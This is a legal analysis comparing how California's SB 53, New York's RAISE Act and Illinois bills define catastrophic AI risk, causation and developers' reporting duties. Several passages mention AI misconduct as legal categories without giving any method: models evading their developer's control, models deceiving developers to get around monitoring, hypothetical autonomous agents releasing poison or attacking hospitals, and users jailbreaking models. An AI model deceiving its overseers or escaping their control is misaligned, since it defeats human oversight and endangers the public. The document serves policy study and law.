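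The condition about prevention is not met if Company A expected attempts like this and took every precaution a competent developer would take, but the customer got through anyway. He might have split his project into hundreds of innocent-looking questions and asked them from different accounts, so that no known filter could have connected them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses a related argument in negligence law, that a user who jailbreaks a model (gets around its safeguards) breaks the chain of causation. The developer would have to prove who the user was, that he jailbroke the model and "possibly" that its safeguards were sufficient. Under the New York clause, the quality of the safeguards would be central, so a jailbreak alone would not protect Company A if the trick was well known and easy to block.

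Grammatically, this condition requires that the developer could have prevented or mitigated the person's conduct, although Baker McKenzie takes it to mean the harm. If Company A could not have stopped the customer but a quick call to the police would have saved half the victims, the call would have mitigated the harm but arguably not the conduct. Baker McKenzie's reading is probably what legislators meant, since people seldom speak of mitigating conduct.

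The listed precautions also don't expressly include keeping the model off the market. If a model were so capable that no design, security measure or protocol could stop people from making weapons with it, its developer could argue that nothing on the list would have prevented an attack with those weapons, so the attack was not a critical harm. The ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm might then fail to cover the most dangerous models. A court could have avoided this result by treating a decision to withhold a model as a "safety protocol", which seems a natural enough reading.

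### When an AI agent comes between

The clause covers only a "human actor". The act elsewhere defines "person" to include companies and other organizations, but the clause doesn't use that word. A company acts through its staff, so the clause might well have applied to harm that employees inflict. An AI agent is much harder to fit within the wording. Suppose Company A's model gives a recipe for a toxic chemical to an agent running on Company B's model. With nobody watching, the agent orders the ingredients, has an automated laboratory make the chemical, and vents it over a town.

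On one reading, the clause does not protect Company A. The only causal question would be whether its release of the model had caused or materially enabled the deaths, and it would not matter whether the agent's conduct was a probable consequence. The text supports this reading because the definition mentions AI models acting without human intervention just before it limits the clause to humans. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a blogger's review of the bill, similarly took the definition as a sign that lawmakers did not want anyone to escape liability by having an AI carry out the act.

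The silence could also mean that legislators left the question to the ordinary law of causation. "Caused" would then have its usual limits, including the rule on superseding causes, and Company A could argue that nobody could have foreseen what B's agent did. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort liability for AI agents, argues that the unpredictability of language models makes foreseeability hard to apply. If neither party could foresee how the harm would happen, the foreseeability limit becomes "a legal fiction applied retroactively". Some scholars reply that foreseeing the general kind of failure is enough. The paper accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but not that it settles how to divide fault among several parties.

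On either reading, Company A has less protection when an agent does the harm than when a person does, because the state never has to show that the agent's conduct was probable. This makes some sense, because a person who decides to kill can be blamed and punished and an agent can't. But Company A has no more control over another company's agent than over a stranger, so the distinction is rather arbitrary from its point of view. Denying Company A the clause's protection fits the wording better, though a court might still have used the ordinary rules to exclude a freakish chain of events.

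Often a person will have instructed the agent. If a terrorist tells B's agent to attack the town and then leaves it to work alone, Company A could say that the terrorist inflicted the harm and used the agent as his tool. The clause would then apply after all. If the agent attacked through hospital computers instead of with a chemical, the attorney general would also have to show that it acted without meaningful human intervention. The agent could meet that test even if the terrorist inflicted the harm, provided that giving an order counts as inflicting harm but not as intervening in how the agent carries it out.

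### Blaming another person, entity or factor

A separate provision, the other-responsible-party defense, preserved a large developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm. This phrase is much broader than "human actor" and could include a rival company, a hospital that failed to install a patch, or an agent. In the hospital case, A and B could each blame the other and the contractor.

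The provision contained no rule for how a court should treat these assertions or divide responsibility. It allowed a developer to argue that someone else "may be responsible," but did not entitle the developer to win by showing that someone else had contributed. The provision stated that nothing in "this subdivision" prevented such an assertion, but the subdivision contained nothing else, so the drafters probably meant the whole section or the whole article.

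A developer could not necessarily have avoided a fine by blaming others, because the violation was a breach of the developer's own duties, such as deploying a model without appropriate safeguards. Developer A could have committed such a breach even if B's agent did most of the damage, or if no disaster had happened. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Evidence about B might have lowered the fine, which depended on the severity of the violation. Victims could not sue under the act, but it did not affect their rights under other laws.

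### Distilled models and combinations with other software

SB 1047 had treated some companies that fine-tuned a model as developers with their own duties. But under New York's act, according to Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill*, giving a frontier model further training did not make a company accountable for critical harms. The act did cover knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if its computing power cost more than $5 million, a twentieth of the usual minimum, even if it did not meet the threshold of 10^26 operations.

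The rule imposed duties only on large developers, which must have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. If Company C spent $8 million distilling Company A's model, it would have made a frontier model but would have no duties. It would become a large developer if it made 13 such models, for a total of $104 million. Company A would have duties from the start for an $8 million distilled version of its own model, because it had already spent more than $100 million. The rule would not cover a model distilled from C's model, because it applied only to distillation from a model above the ordinary thresholds.

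Distillation makes it harder to say which company's model enabled an attack. If company C distills company A's model and a terrorist uses C's model to build a weapon, A's release of the original may also have materially enabled the attack. The intervening-actor clause concerns only the person who inflicts the harm, so C's distillation would not count as an intervening act. A would have to blame C under the other-responsible-party provision or argue that its own part in the attack was not substantial.

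New York also left out SB 1047's exclusion for models combined with other software. It required each large developer to have a safety and security protocol with a detailed testing procedure that covered whether the model could "be combined with other software" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Company A would therefore have had to consider what a model good at finding flaws could do alongside one good at exploiting them. It would also have had to keep its test results, where reasonably possible, while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. If the tests had revealed the danger, A could hardly have claimed later that the combination was unforeseeable.

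No developer can test its model with software that doesn't exist yet. The act required a yearly review of the protocol to account for changes in the developer's own models and in industry practice, but it didn't mention new models from other companies. If B released its agent a month after A's review, A's model could become much more dangerous without changing, and the next scheduled review might be 11 months away.

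### Was the clause fair, or too strict?

The clause reasonably addressed a complaint made about SB 1047, that developers would be liable for the acts of strangers. A developer that had taken sensible precautions would not be liable for harm by a criminal who got around them. Much of the test was familiar from tort law, where courts already use the substantial-factor test and, in defective-product cases, often consider whether the maker could have chosen a safer design. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought that a developer could meet all these conditions only if it had made a serious mistake. That is fair when a person inflicts the harm, but the conditions would not protect a developer in the same way if an AI agent did.

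The case against the clause rests mainly on the word "probable". In *Derdiarian*, the street excavation case, New York's highest court required only a normal or foreseeable consequence. A car breaking through a weak barricade was foreseeable but may not have been probable, so the contractor might have won under the RAISE Act's wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* likewise describes New York's test as narrower than California's. However, its summary reverses the condition about prevention, describing it as harm that could not have been reasonably prevented.

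The word "probable" also fits poorly with the act's purpose. People normally take more care over a small chance of a terrible accident than over a small chance of a minor one, and negligence law expects them to. If a developer knew of a 10% chance each year that a customer would use its model to kill hundreds of people, most people would want it to take precautions. Under the clause, the developer could argue that such an attack was not a probable consequence of releasing the model, and therefore not a critical harm it had a duty to guard against.

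Defenders of the clause could reply that "probable consequence" is an old legal phrase, which judges don't always take to mean more likely than not. That might have persuaded a court, but developers would have had to plan around a meaning that the text doesn't give. Defenders could also say that victims could still have sued under ordinary tort law, but that does little for people who have not been hurt yet, whom the act was mainly meant to protect. The amended act dropped the language about substantial factors and probable consequences altogether (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Removing only the words "as a probable consequence" would have dealt with the main objection, because the condition would then have been close to the test in *Derdiarian*.

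## 2025: California's SB 53 and risk to which a model would "materially contribute"

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 is much milder. It doesn't forbid developers to release a dangerous model, and its definition of catastrophic risk mostly determines what companies have to study and disclose.

### The definition, part by part

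Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- the risk is "foreseeable and material"
- a frontier developer would "materially contribute" to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model
- the harm kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or costs more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property
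- the harm arises from "a single incident"
- in that incident, a frontier model does one of three things

A model can meet the last condition in three ways. It can give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user.

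The act uses "material" to describe the risk as well as the contribution, and defines neither use. Suppose one model has a 1-in-10 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to one that kills 6,000. The expected number of deaths is six for both, but the second developer might argue that its risk is immaterial because it is so unlikely. The legislature's findings weaken that argument because they call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

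An early draft of the definition covered only a developer's development, storage and deployment of a model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for an April 8 hearing. The later addition of "use" made it clear that the definition covers a model that a company keeps for its own staff. The text also refers to "a" frontier model rather than the developer's own, so it may cover a frontier developer's use of a model that another company trained.

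The 60 patients in the hospital case would meet the threshold, but it is harder to apply when a model makes an attack worse. Suppose a group could have killed 30 people with a crude poison, and a model's advice makes the poison strong enough to kill 70. The developer could argue that the model contributed to only 40 deaths, which is too few. The attorney general could answer that the stronger poison killed all 70, so the advice contributed to every death, even though some of the victims would have died anyway. The second argument seems to me the better reading of "contribute", but the act doesn't settle the question.

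Property includes intangible property such as data, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If an attack destroys $700 million of a bank's records and equipment and the bank's shares then lose $8 billion in value, the damage is still below the threshold.

Under SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE Act, a harmful act by any AI model could count, as long as a model above their thresholds had helped to bring it about. Under SB 53, a frontier model must carry out the act. The legislature conceded in its findings that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

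The act also has no equivalent of New York's three conditions for harm that another person inflicts. A criminal customer's role in a disaster matters only if it makes the risk less foreseeable or the model's contribution less material.

### What the final wording dropped

SB 53 began as a short bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Its central term was then "critical risk", which required the developer's work to "result in" the harm. By July, legislators had replaced "result in" and added duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, sets out the July 8 draft and the amendments that Wiener had accepted.

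| Version (2025) | Causal phrase | Deaths or serious injuries | How harm adds up | Cyberattacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 27 | "will result in" | More than 100 | No rule | Any |
| July 8 | "will materially contribute to" | More than 100 | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Those a model can conduct or assist in |
| July 16 amendments | Unchanged | More than 50 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
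| Enacted | Unchanged | More than 50 | "single incident" | Those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |

The loss of "scheme, or course of conduct" matters most for harm that builds up gradually. Suppose an agent defrauds 60,000 people of $20,000 each over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. The July drafts would have counted this as one scheme. Under the enacted text, the developer can argue that these were 60,000 separate incidents, each far below $1 billion. The list of crimes still includes "theft by false pretense", although a fraud rarely takes $1 billion at once.

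The same problem arises if an agent attacks 30 hospitals over six weeks and three patients die at each. The act doesn't define "incident" and requires courts to interpret its provisions liberally, so the attorney general could argue that the attacks are a single incident because one agent was carrying out one instruction. The drafting history, however, helps the developer. A second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), prepared by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September 11 hearing, lists "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the changes legislators made to address opposition. A court could reasonably infer that they meant to exclude campaigns of separate attacks.

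Under the single-incident rule, the harm can occur over time. If someone releases a virus in an airport and 5,000 people die over the next eight months, the deaths still arise from one release.

The final text also dropped help with cyberattacks that people direct. The July version would have covered a model that assisted a hacker who chose the targets and launched the attacks himself. Now the model must either act without meaningful oversight or have evaded someone's control. For weapons, expert-level assistance is enough, however closely the user supervises the model.

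### Three readings of "materially contribute"

A court could take "materially contribute" to mean that the model's part was more than trivial, that it was necessary for the harm, or that it meaningfully increased the risk. The choice matters when a model's help was useful but not decisive. Suppose a group trying to make a nerve agent asks Company A's model for help, and later releases the chemical and kills 80 people.

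| What the model did | More than trivial? | Necessary? | Real increase in risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated a pump manual that the group hardly needed | No | No | No |
| Solved a step that the group's chemist would have solved a month later | Yes | Probably not | Only if the delay would have made failure or arrest much more likely |
| Solved a step that a rival's model would also have solved | Yes | Arguably not | Yes, compared with a world without such models |
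| Solved a step that nobody else could have solved for the group | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The text best supports the more-than-trivial reading. Legislators replaced "result in", which suggests a but-for cause, with "materially contribute", which suggests one cause among several. The reading also matches California's usual explanation of a substantial factor and the British rule about contributions that are more than negligible.

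The act's whistleblower provisions also support this reading. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the protected activity was a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision. The employer can then defend itself by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. Under these provisions, something can contribute to an outcome without being necessary for it, and but-for causation comes up only in the employer's defense. The definition of catastrophic risk has no such defense.

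Supporters of the necessity reading can argue that "materially" must add something to "contribute", and that a contribution is material only if it changes the outcome. They can also point to the optional but-for sentence in California's jury instruction. But if the legislature had wanted a but-for test, it could have used "cause", as the act does elsewhere. The reading also makes risk assessment awkward, because a developer can't know before releasing a model whether some future terrorist will have a chemist who doesn't need the model.

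The main support for the increased-risk reading is the legislative history. A working group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 had advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill defined catastrophic risk "to that end". On this reading, a developer should compare the chance of a disaster with and without the model.

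It is unclear how much a model has to increase a risk to "materially contribute" to it. Suppose a group's attack has a 4% chance of success without the model and a 5% chance with it. The model has increased the risk by a quarter, which many people would call material. But if the attack succeeds, the chance that it would have failed without the model is only (5 − 4) / 5, or 20%, assuming that the model's help never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. If the chance of success without the model was 1%, the figure is (5 − 1) / 5, or 80%. Without better evidence about the particular attack, the model was more likely than not a necessary cause only if it more than doubled the risk.

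The wording supports this reading less than the history does. If contributing to deaths means increasing the risk of them, then a catastrophic risk is a risk of increasing a risk, which is an odd thing to define. The legislature also wrote "materially increased catastrophic risk" in its list of reportable incidents, so it could have referred to an increase here too if it had meant one.

The more-than-trivial reading seems the most likely to prevail. The choice of reading might matter little to a developer assessing a model before release, because it has to estimate how much the model would help attackers in any case. After a disaster, whether the developer had to report it could depend on which reading applies.

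### Who could choose between them

SB 53 gives no agency a general power to interpret the phrase. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations that let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

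California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may still have to interpret "materially contribute" when it reviews incidents. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. Developers' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual summaries the office must produce from 2027 will be anonymized. Outsiders might therefore learn little about how it interprets the phrase.

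A court is more likely to give a public answer. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's fines, but employees can bring their own cases under the whistleblower provisions, which use the same causal phrase. The first judge to interpret that phrase might have to do so in a dispute about why a company fired a safety researcher.

*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a lawsuit against OpenAI on November 15, 2026. The state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A claim under SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk could require a court to decide what "catastrophic risk" covers, though claims under other laws might not.

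### Public information, the federal government and combined software

Three exclusions narrow the definition. The first covers risk from information that a frontier model outputs, if the public can get that information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, whether or not it is large enough to be a frontier model.

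A recipe that people can get only from another company's chatbot therefore doesn't count as public, even if the chatbot is free. Without this limit, two companies whose models gave out the same recipe could each cite the other's model, and neither would have to treat the recipe as a catastrophic risk. A single release could excuse every other company in the same way. SB 1047 excluded only covered models as alternative sources, so a developer might have been able to cite a smaller company's chatbot.

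This also weakens the argument that a model's help wasn't material because a rival's model would have given the same help. It would be strange to exclude the rival's model as a source of public information but accept it as proof that the first model made no difference. The exclusion covers only information, however, so the argument may still hold for other kinds of help.

It is less clear what happens if someone posts the chatbot's recipe on a forum. The developer could argue that the forum is now the source, and the attorney general could argue that it is still a foundation model. The developer's reading is more natural, but it would let companies benefit from one another's leaks.

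SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's requirement that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get the information. If a single obscure journal article contains a complete method for making a toxin, a model that repeats it may fall within the exclusion, even though few people would have found the article. If the model pieces the method together from 40 articles, the public sources probably don't contain it in a substantially similar form. The Assembly committee similarly distinguished a search engine that directs someone to information about deadly pathogens from a model that explains how to make a new one. The exclusion also doesn't cover what a model does with information, such as ordering the ingredients.

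Another exclusion covers risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", which would presumably include a lawful military cyber operation. It doesn't mention state or foreign governments.

The last is the combination exclusion, which excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". SB 53 drops SB 1047's mention of other models and makes the exclusion depend on the model's contribution to the harm itself. The second change avoids the odd results of SB 1047's wording.

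A developer's opponents could argue that "other software" no longer includes models. That seems doubtful, since a model is software in the ordinary sense. It would also rarely matter, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, so the exclusion mostly removes harm that the definition doesn't cover anyway. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarizes the exclusion as harm to which the model "did not materially contribute".

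The exclusion may still have a small effect, because it concerns what the model contributes to the harm, while the main definition concerns what the developer's activity contributes. If a company deploys a sound model inside badly written control software, and the software causes nearly all the damage, the company could argue that the exclusion applies even though its deployment contributed to the harm. The wording also implies that a model can be one cause of a harm without materially contributing to it, which counts against the view that every but-for cause is a material contribution.

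### Models that other people modify

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's "covered model derivatives". It deals with modified models mainly through its definition of "deploy", which covers making a frontier model available to outsiders to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A company that publishes a model's weights so that others can modify them has therefore deployed it. If people will foreseeably remove the model's safeguards and use it to make weapons, that can count as a catastrophic risk from the original developer's deployment.

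A person who modifies the model usually has no duties under SB 53. To be a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. Suppose Company A trains an open model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a medical software firm fine-tunes it with 10^24. The modified model is apparently still a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. But the firm used only a hundredth of the threshold, so it isn't a frontier developer. The robotics company that became a developer under SB 1047 by fine-tuning a model with 4 × 10^25 operations wouldn't be a frontier developer under SB 53 either.

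Under this rule, a frontier model could have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another retrains it with 4 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but neither company has exceeded the threshold itself. The state could argue that the second company should be treated as having used the whole total, since the definition of a frontier model includes earlier training. That reading is hard to reconcile with the requirement that "the person has used" the computing power, and it would also make the medical firm a frontier developer.

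The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked legislators to give original developers more protection by excluding models that unaffiliated parties had "substantially modified". In their letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, they warned that accountability would otherwise be "muddled" and innovation would suffer. The enacted text has no such exclusion.

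Their complaint has some merit, because an original developer can't know everything others will do to its model. But excluding modified models would often have left nobody with duties, since those who only lightly fine-tune a model have none. SB 53 also burdens the original developer less than SB 1047 would have. The developer has to assess foreseeable modifications and follow its own framework, but SB 53 doesn't fine it merely because someone else made the model dangerous.

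### The four critical safety incidents

Frontier developers must report four kinds of event:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, if someone dies or is hurt as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it kills or injures someone
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

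Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The developer must report any deception that does count, even if nobody was hurt.

Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it is reportable if it injures even one person, but a catastrophic risk arguably materializes only if the harm reaches the full threshold. Suppose an agent obeys a terrorist's order to attack a water system and kills 12 people. Nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it, and it didn't deceive its developer. The developer could say that it has nothing to report because the attack didn't have more than 50 victims. The attorney general could reply that the risk had begun to materialize, but that reading stretches the statute's wording.

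The July 8 draft would have required developers to report more events. They would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if it hurt nobody, deception by a model even if it didn't show an increased risk, and loss of control even if it caused only property damage. Legislators later limited several categories to events that result in actual harm. Under the final text, a developer doesn't have to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident until someone is hurt, and the thief may have made many copies by then.

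The whistleblower provisions are wider because they cover all foundation models and include theft of weights that leads to property damage. The law can therefore protect an employee responsible for managing these risks who warns the state about a danger from a frontier developer's smaller model, even though the company is only "encouraged" to report incidents involving such models.

The 15-day reporting duty covers any incident "pertaining to one or more" of the company's frontier models. If two of its models are involved in the same incident, the duty applies even if the company hasn't worked out which contributed more. "Pertaining to" is a looser link than "caused by", although the event must still qualify as one of the four kinds of incident. The phrase covers only the company's own models, and it is uncertain whether a copy that someone outside the company has modified still counts as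 one.

A report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The act doesn't require the developer to name other companies' models or tools that played a part. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

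The industry groups objected that developers might not know all the facts within 15 days. The act lets a developer amend its report if it learns more, which helps when the cause is uncertain. But the act sets no standard for how sure a developer must be that its model materially contributed to a disaster before the developer has "discovered" a critical safety incident. A company that waits for certainty could argue that the 15 days haven't started.

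## 2026: New York and Illinois adopt California's definition

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk in 2026 but changed some of the rules around it, including how sure a developer must be before it reports an incident. A rival bill in Illinois would instead have used causal wording to protect developers from lawsuits.

### How New York replaced its own act

Before Governor Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, she proposed replacing it with SB 53's wording. The AI policy newsletter Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* reported this under the headline that she "guts the RAISE Act". Senator Gounardes introduced the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S8828, on January 8, 2026. It repeals the entire old article and adds a new one. The repeal takes effect on January 1, 2027, the day the old article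 would have taken effect.

The new article does not use the term "critical harm" and has no intervening-actor clause. It adopts California's lower threshold of more than 50 victims and its requirement that a frontier model carry out the harmful act. It also drops the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* listed that ban among the first version's main duties.

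Without the intervening-actor clause, a developer can no longer argue that a 10% yearly chance of a chemical attack by one of its users falls short of a "probable consequence". The risk only has to be foreseeable and material, and a 10% chance of hundreds of deaths surely is. The old clause also protected a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution, and the new definition has no such exception. This omission has a limited effect on developers because the new act requires them to study and disclose the risk but doesn't forbid them to take it.

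New York also shortened its list of reportable events. According to the National Law Review's summary, the first act's list included theft or accidental release of a model's weights, critical failure of its controls, and unauthorized use. The new list is California's, under which the theft of weights is reportable only if someone is hurt.

The amendment "preserved several important provisions" of the original, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. One provision it kept lets a large developer assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm. California and Illinois have no similar provision. It seems out of place in the new act, because no fine there depends on having caused harm.

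The provision might be more useful in an ordinary lawsuit. If Company A reports the hospital deaths as harm from a catastrophic risk, it implies that its work with the model materially contributed to them, and the victims' lawyers could try to use the report as an admission. Company A could then answer that the act allows it to blame Company B.

### What happened to distilled models

The new definition omits the first act's special $5 million threshold for distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output. Like any other model, a distilled model now qualifies only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later changes to the model. Training a small model from scratch on a larger one's answers doesn't modify the larger one, so the larger model's training presumably doesn't count toward the small model's total.

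This leaves a gap in reporting. If Company C spent $8 million and 4 × 10^24 operations distilling Company A's model, and a terrorist used the result to make a nerve agent that killed 90 people, probably neither company would have to report the attack. The expert help has to come from a frontier model. C's model would have been one under the first act but isn't now, and A can say that its own model never helped the terrorist.

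The result could be different if C had started from an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and trained it further on A's answers. The resulting model would be a frontier model because the original training run counts. In New York, C still wouldn't be a frontier developer because it hadn't used that much computing power itself.

### The three texts compared

The definitions of catastrophic risk in the three acts match word for word, apart from style and numbering. So do the three exclusions, including the combination exclusion, and the four kinds of critical safety incident. The Illinois definition applies "materially contribute" to both deaths and property damage. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* instead describes it as covering a risk that a developer's work will contribute to deaths or "result in" property damage, which would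 be a stricter test for property than for people.

The differences lie in the surrounding provisions, and the most important one for attribution is who counts as a frontier developer. In California and New York, the person must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The Illinois act omits that wording and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model, which include the original training run. Latham & Watkins call the Illinois thresholds "materially identical" to the other states', which isn't quite right given this difference.

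In the earlier example, one company trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a second company retrained it with 4 × 10^25. The finished model probably has no frontier developer in California, but in Illinois the second company has arguably trained a frontier model using enough computing power, once the first company's operations are included.

Under the same reading, a bank with $2 billion in revenue that lightly fine-tunes an open frontier model could become a large frontier developer and have to write a safety framework and hire an auditor. Legislators probably didn't intend that, and a court could avoid it by counting only the computing power the bank itself used. But that narrower reading would bring back the gap in California's law.

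Under all the acts, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to outsiders mainly for developing or evaluating it. Illinois adds "researching" it to those purposes. The addition should rarely affect the causal test, because the developer's development, storage or use of the model can still contribute to a harm.

The reporting rules differ more. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and the act doesn't specify how sure the developer must be that one occurred. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours after learning facts that would support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company whose logs support that belief can't wait for a two-week investigation to finish before reporting.

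New York has the same 72-hour rule but adds an alternative deadline of 72 hours from "a determination" that an incident has occurred. The law does not specify which deadline applies if the two differ. The company with the damning logs could argue that the 72 hours start when the investigation ends. The state could reply that this reading would make the reasonable-belief test pointless, and the state's argument seems better.

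| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Duty to have a safety framework | In force | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
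| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| General power to make rules | No | Yes | No |

The difference in the last row could eventually give the two definitions different meanings. New York's new office may adopt regulations to implement the act, and one of them might well explain "materially contribute". In Illinois, the phrase would be interpreted mainly by judges, who are used to a but-for test. The same model could then count as having materially contributed to a disaster under one state's law but not the other's, even though the statutes use the same words.

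### What the causal words now decide

In all three states, the definition determines which dangers a large developer's framework must address. If Company A expects criminals to combine its model with other tools to attack hospitals, it must consider whether its model would materially contribute to the harm. It must publish a summary of its assessment when it releases the model. New York requires somewhat more than the others, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles these risks.

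The definition also determines what a developer must report. In Illinois, the reporting duty starts a year before the framework duty, so a developer could have to decide in 2027 whether its model had materially contributed to a disaster, before the law requires it to have a process for making that decision.

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will also have to interpret the wording. Wilson Sonsini describes the audit requirement as the first in a US state AI law. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

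A developer's framework might consider only disasters that could not happen without its model. An auditor who thinks "materially contribute" covers lesser forms of help would then have to decide whether to list the narrower reading as a deviation from the act. Audit reports might be the first public interpretations of the phrase. They won't settle who caused any particular disaster, because the audit doesn't cover the section on incident reports. At most, the auditor could check whether the company had followed its own framework's process for identifying incidents.

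The New York and Illinois acts state that they create no private right of action, and only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's fines. Victims can still sue for compensation under ordinary tort law, where courts would apply their existing tests rather than the statutes' causal wording. The published documents might help victims, because a developer that had assessed the risk of an attack like the one in the hospital case would struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen it.

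The main fines in New York and Illinois, like California's, apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but don't face these fines if they fail to. Illinois, like California, protects whistleblowers, but an employee who wanted to sue would apparently have to rely on the state's separate Whistleblower Act. New York's amendment has no whistleblower section.

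Illinois's SB 315 began as SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which defined catastrophic risk in the same way but would have barred large developers from using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable amount of it. A dispute over "materially contribute" could then have decided whether a company was allowed to release its model, whereas a similar dispute under SB 315 is about paperwork, which may still be important.

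The earlier bill also defined one type of reportable incident as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a catastrophic risk that had materialized. SB 315 requires only "harm" from such a risk. The attorney general could argue that Illinois dropped the numbers so that an attack with 12 victims would count, but that argument is weak if legislators copied California's wording, as they seem to have done.

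### SB 3444 and the liability shield

SB 3261 and SB 3444 were before the Illinois Senate at the same time. Senator Bill Cunningham had introduced SB 3444 in February. He also chaired the panel that heard testimony on the AI bills in April, according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026).

SB 3444 would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The Illinois General Assembly's synopsis describes these as harms "caused by the frontier model", but the bill defines them more broadly, as harm "caused or materially enabled by a frontier model". The rest of the definition closely follows the first RAISE Act's, including its threshold of 100 victims or $1 billion of damage.

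The phrase came from SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, where a broad reading of "enabled" would have required developers to guard against more harms. In SB 3444, the same reading would have blocked more lawsuits.

A developer would therefore want to argue opposite things under the two Illinois bills. Suppose Company A's model saves a terrorist group a month's work on a nerve agent that kills 150 people. Under SB 315, A would want to argue that this help was not a material contribution, so it has nothing to report. If the victims sued and SB 3444 applied, A would want to argue that the help materially enabled the attack, so it is immune. It could also argue that help too slight to have materially enabled the deaths was too slight to have caused them under tort law. The victims would have to show either that the help was enough to cause the deaths under tort law but not enough to materially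 enable them, or that A had been reckless.

SB 3444 also lacked SB 53's exclusions for public information and combined software. Those exclusions reduce what developers must assess under SB 53, but adding them to SB 3444's liability shield would have restored some victims' right to sue.

### Which developers would a joint harm have shielded?

The shield would easily have covered joint harm, since several models can each materially enable the same disaster. But it would have protected only developers, which the bill defined as those who had trained, or started training, at least one frontier model.

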